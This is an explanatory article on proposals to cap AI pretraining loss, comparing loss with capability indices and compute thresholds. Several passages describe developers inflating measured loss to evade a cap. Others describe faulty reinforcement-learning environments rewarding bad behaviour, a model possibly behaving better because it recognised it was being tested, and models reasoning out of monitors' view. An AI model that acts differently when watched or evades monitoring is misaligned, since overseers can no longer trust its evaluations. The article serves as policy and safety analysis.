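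Loss and capability also began improving faster at different times. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, possibly for the same reason. But OpenAI's loss was almost flat when its scores sped up. When its loss began to fall quickly in 2026, METR found no equal acceleration in ECI, according to 机器之心. A developer's loss curve is therefore a poor guide to how fast its finished models improve, at least over a year or two.

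### How much models improve at a fixed perplexity

Ivanov estimated the effect of everything other than perplexity on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The study used 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. It predicted each finished model's ECI score from its base model's loss, corrected for the tokenizer, and its release date:

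ECI = a − b × loss + c × release date in years

Here a, b and c are constants fitted to the 19 models. The equation accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. The estimate of c was 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0, so a model released a year after another with equal base perplexity would score about 7 points higher. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the period. The 6.9 points are 52% of that, with an interval from 35% to 75%. Using web pages, code or miscellaneous text hardly changed the result.

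Ivanov concludes that a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to closed models. The true effect may be smaller, because developers under a cap would put more money and staff into training after pretraining, which might then improve faster than it did in these models.

All 19 models were already reasoning models, so the estimate leaves out the large jump from ordinary models to reasoning ones. Claude Sonnet gained 10.5 index points in eight months at the same loss, and the step from GPT-4o to o3 added 22 points in less than a year. Another advance like that would make a cap on perplexity much less effective.

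Other problems could have made the estimate too high. Newer models usually have better base models, so if perplexity on the chosen texts is an imperfect measure of pretraining quality, part of pretraining's effect is counted as an effect of release date. The effect of any training aimed at the benchmarks in the index is counted the same way. The 52% also comes from dividing a trend across all 19 models by a trend among only the best ones. Dividing by Epoch AI's own estimate of frontier progress, 16.6 points a year, would give 42%.

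The interval of 35% to 75% is probably also too narrow, because it is based on 19 models, and models from the same developer share methods and data. Restricting the analysis to one developer's models changed the result more than the choice of text did, although 52% stayed within the error bars. The study is good evidence that ability keeps rising at a fixed perplexity, but weaker evidence of how much it rises.

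### Perplexity as a limit

Kaplan agrees with Pachocki that loss is an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after its pretraining. Anthropic's figures for June to November 2026 support this. The seven models in the table above form 21 pairs, and in 20 of them the model with the lower loss has the higher index score. In the remaining pair, the unreleased model from August has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but also a lower score. Part of the agreement between loss and score arises because both measures improved throughout the period.

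Loss also has an advantage over training compute, the measure existing laws use, because a threshold based on loss doesn't become looser as algorithms improve. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations. According to 机器之心, most Claude models released in 2026 used less than that, including some that were the most capable at the time. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same loss with less compute, so a compute threshold becomes looser every year.

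Kaplan finds three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss, though. Loss doesn't reflect the effect of reinforcement learning, so a limit between 0.88 and 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Developers could also easily make their loss look worse. And a limit on pretraining alone would encourage them to use more reinforcement learning.

#### Comparing companies and preventing manipulation

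Applying the same loss limit to different models requires measuring their loss in the same unit. Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers Anthropic's loss per token. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 760 nats on the same passage. If one splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their losses per token are 0.76 and 0.61. A rule that stops models whose loss falls below 0.68 would then stop the second model but not the first.

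Readers could compare different companies' loss curves if each company reported bits per byte on the same text. The text couldn't come from one company's code, and it would have to stay secret so that nobody trained on it. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could build such a dataset fairly easily.

Manipulation is harder to rule out. Developers have had little reason so far to overstate their loss, but a limit would give them one. A crude method would be to add a meaningless token to the vocabulary and train the model to give it a probability of 10% everywhere. Every real token's probability would fall by a tenth, raising the loss by 0.105 nats. That would offset eight months of progress in the loss at the rate METR found for 2026. The developer could block the token when the model generates text, so the output would be no worse.

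An auditor would immediately notice both this trick and Ivanov's example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Kaplan's examples are subtler, and each could have an innocent purpose. A developer might change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or switch to text diffusion, which doesn't train a model to predict the next token. It might also test the model on text formatted differently from the training data. Any of these could raise the measured loss without making the finished model weaker.

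Kaplan argues that nobody buys a model for its pretraining loss. A developer could lower a score for overall capability only by selling a worse product or lying about the results, and auditors can detect lying more easily.

Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the pretraining code and data and give the model some extra training to bring out abilities the developer has hidden. Extra training on text like the test set would undo the crude tricks, much as fine-tuning every model first makes benchmark comparisons fairer. But auditors would still need a rule for what counts as a base model. If a developer moved ordinary next-token training into the reinforcement learning stage, which Kaplan considers possible, auditors would need to judge a later checkpoint than the one with the reported loss.

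#### Whether a limit would make models less safe

Kaplan's third drawback depends on the claim that a strong base model with less reinforcement learning is safer than a weak one with more. Anthropic trains models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which consist of tasks and scoring rules. A flawed scoring rule can reward bad behaviour, and 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports evidence from Anthropic that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

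Kaplan also compares four models that went through later training together. Automated tests scored them for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better:

| Model, from weakest base model to strongest | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The scores improve with the base model, but this is weak support for the claim because the comparison doesn't vary the amount of reinforcement learning, which is what a limit would change. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary and notes that Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise it was being tested, which may be why it behaved better.

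There is also evidence for the opposite worry. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less reasoning to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects monitoring models to improve along with the models they monitor. On balance, Kaplan thinks limiting pretraining but not reinforcement learning is riskier, though the published figures don't show whether this is right.

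Larsen and colleagues warn that if developers keep finding better pretraining methods but can't use them, the unused progress will build up. Someone could steal it, or a developer could apply it all at once when the limit ends. If gw is right about OpenAI's two years of delayed research, the fall in loss in 2026 suggests how fast that could happen. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also limit research on pretraining methods. They still support the proposal as it stands, because it would gain time and developers could extend the standard later. But they think existing base models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human.

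#### Anthropic's counterproposal

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, how much AI speeds up AI research, and how involved humans remain. Anthropic had already begun to publish some related figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, including the share of its research and development that AI performs and how it divides its compute.

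Outside evaluators working inside the companies would test models before release, with access similar to that of employees. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to this. Kaplan also supports a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a company wait some days after training a new model before using it for research on AI capabilities.

A limit based on a capability index would catch a model like o3, which a limit on loss alone would miss. But it would catch the model later, because the index requires a finished model, while developers can measure loss throughout pretraining. The index also depends on how evaluators run each model and on benchmarks that eventually become too easy for strong models. Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one, so the three-point lead of Fable 5.2 (179.4) over GPT-6.2 Astra (176.4) may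 not reflect a real difference.
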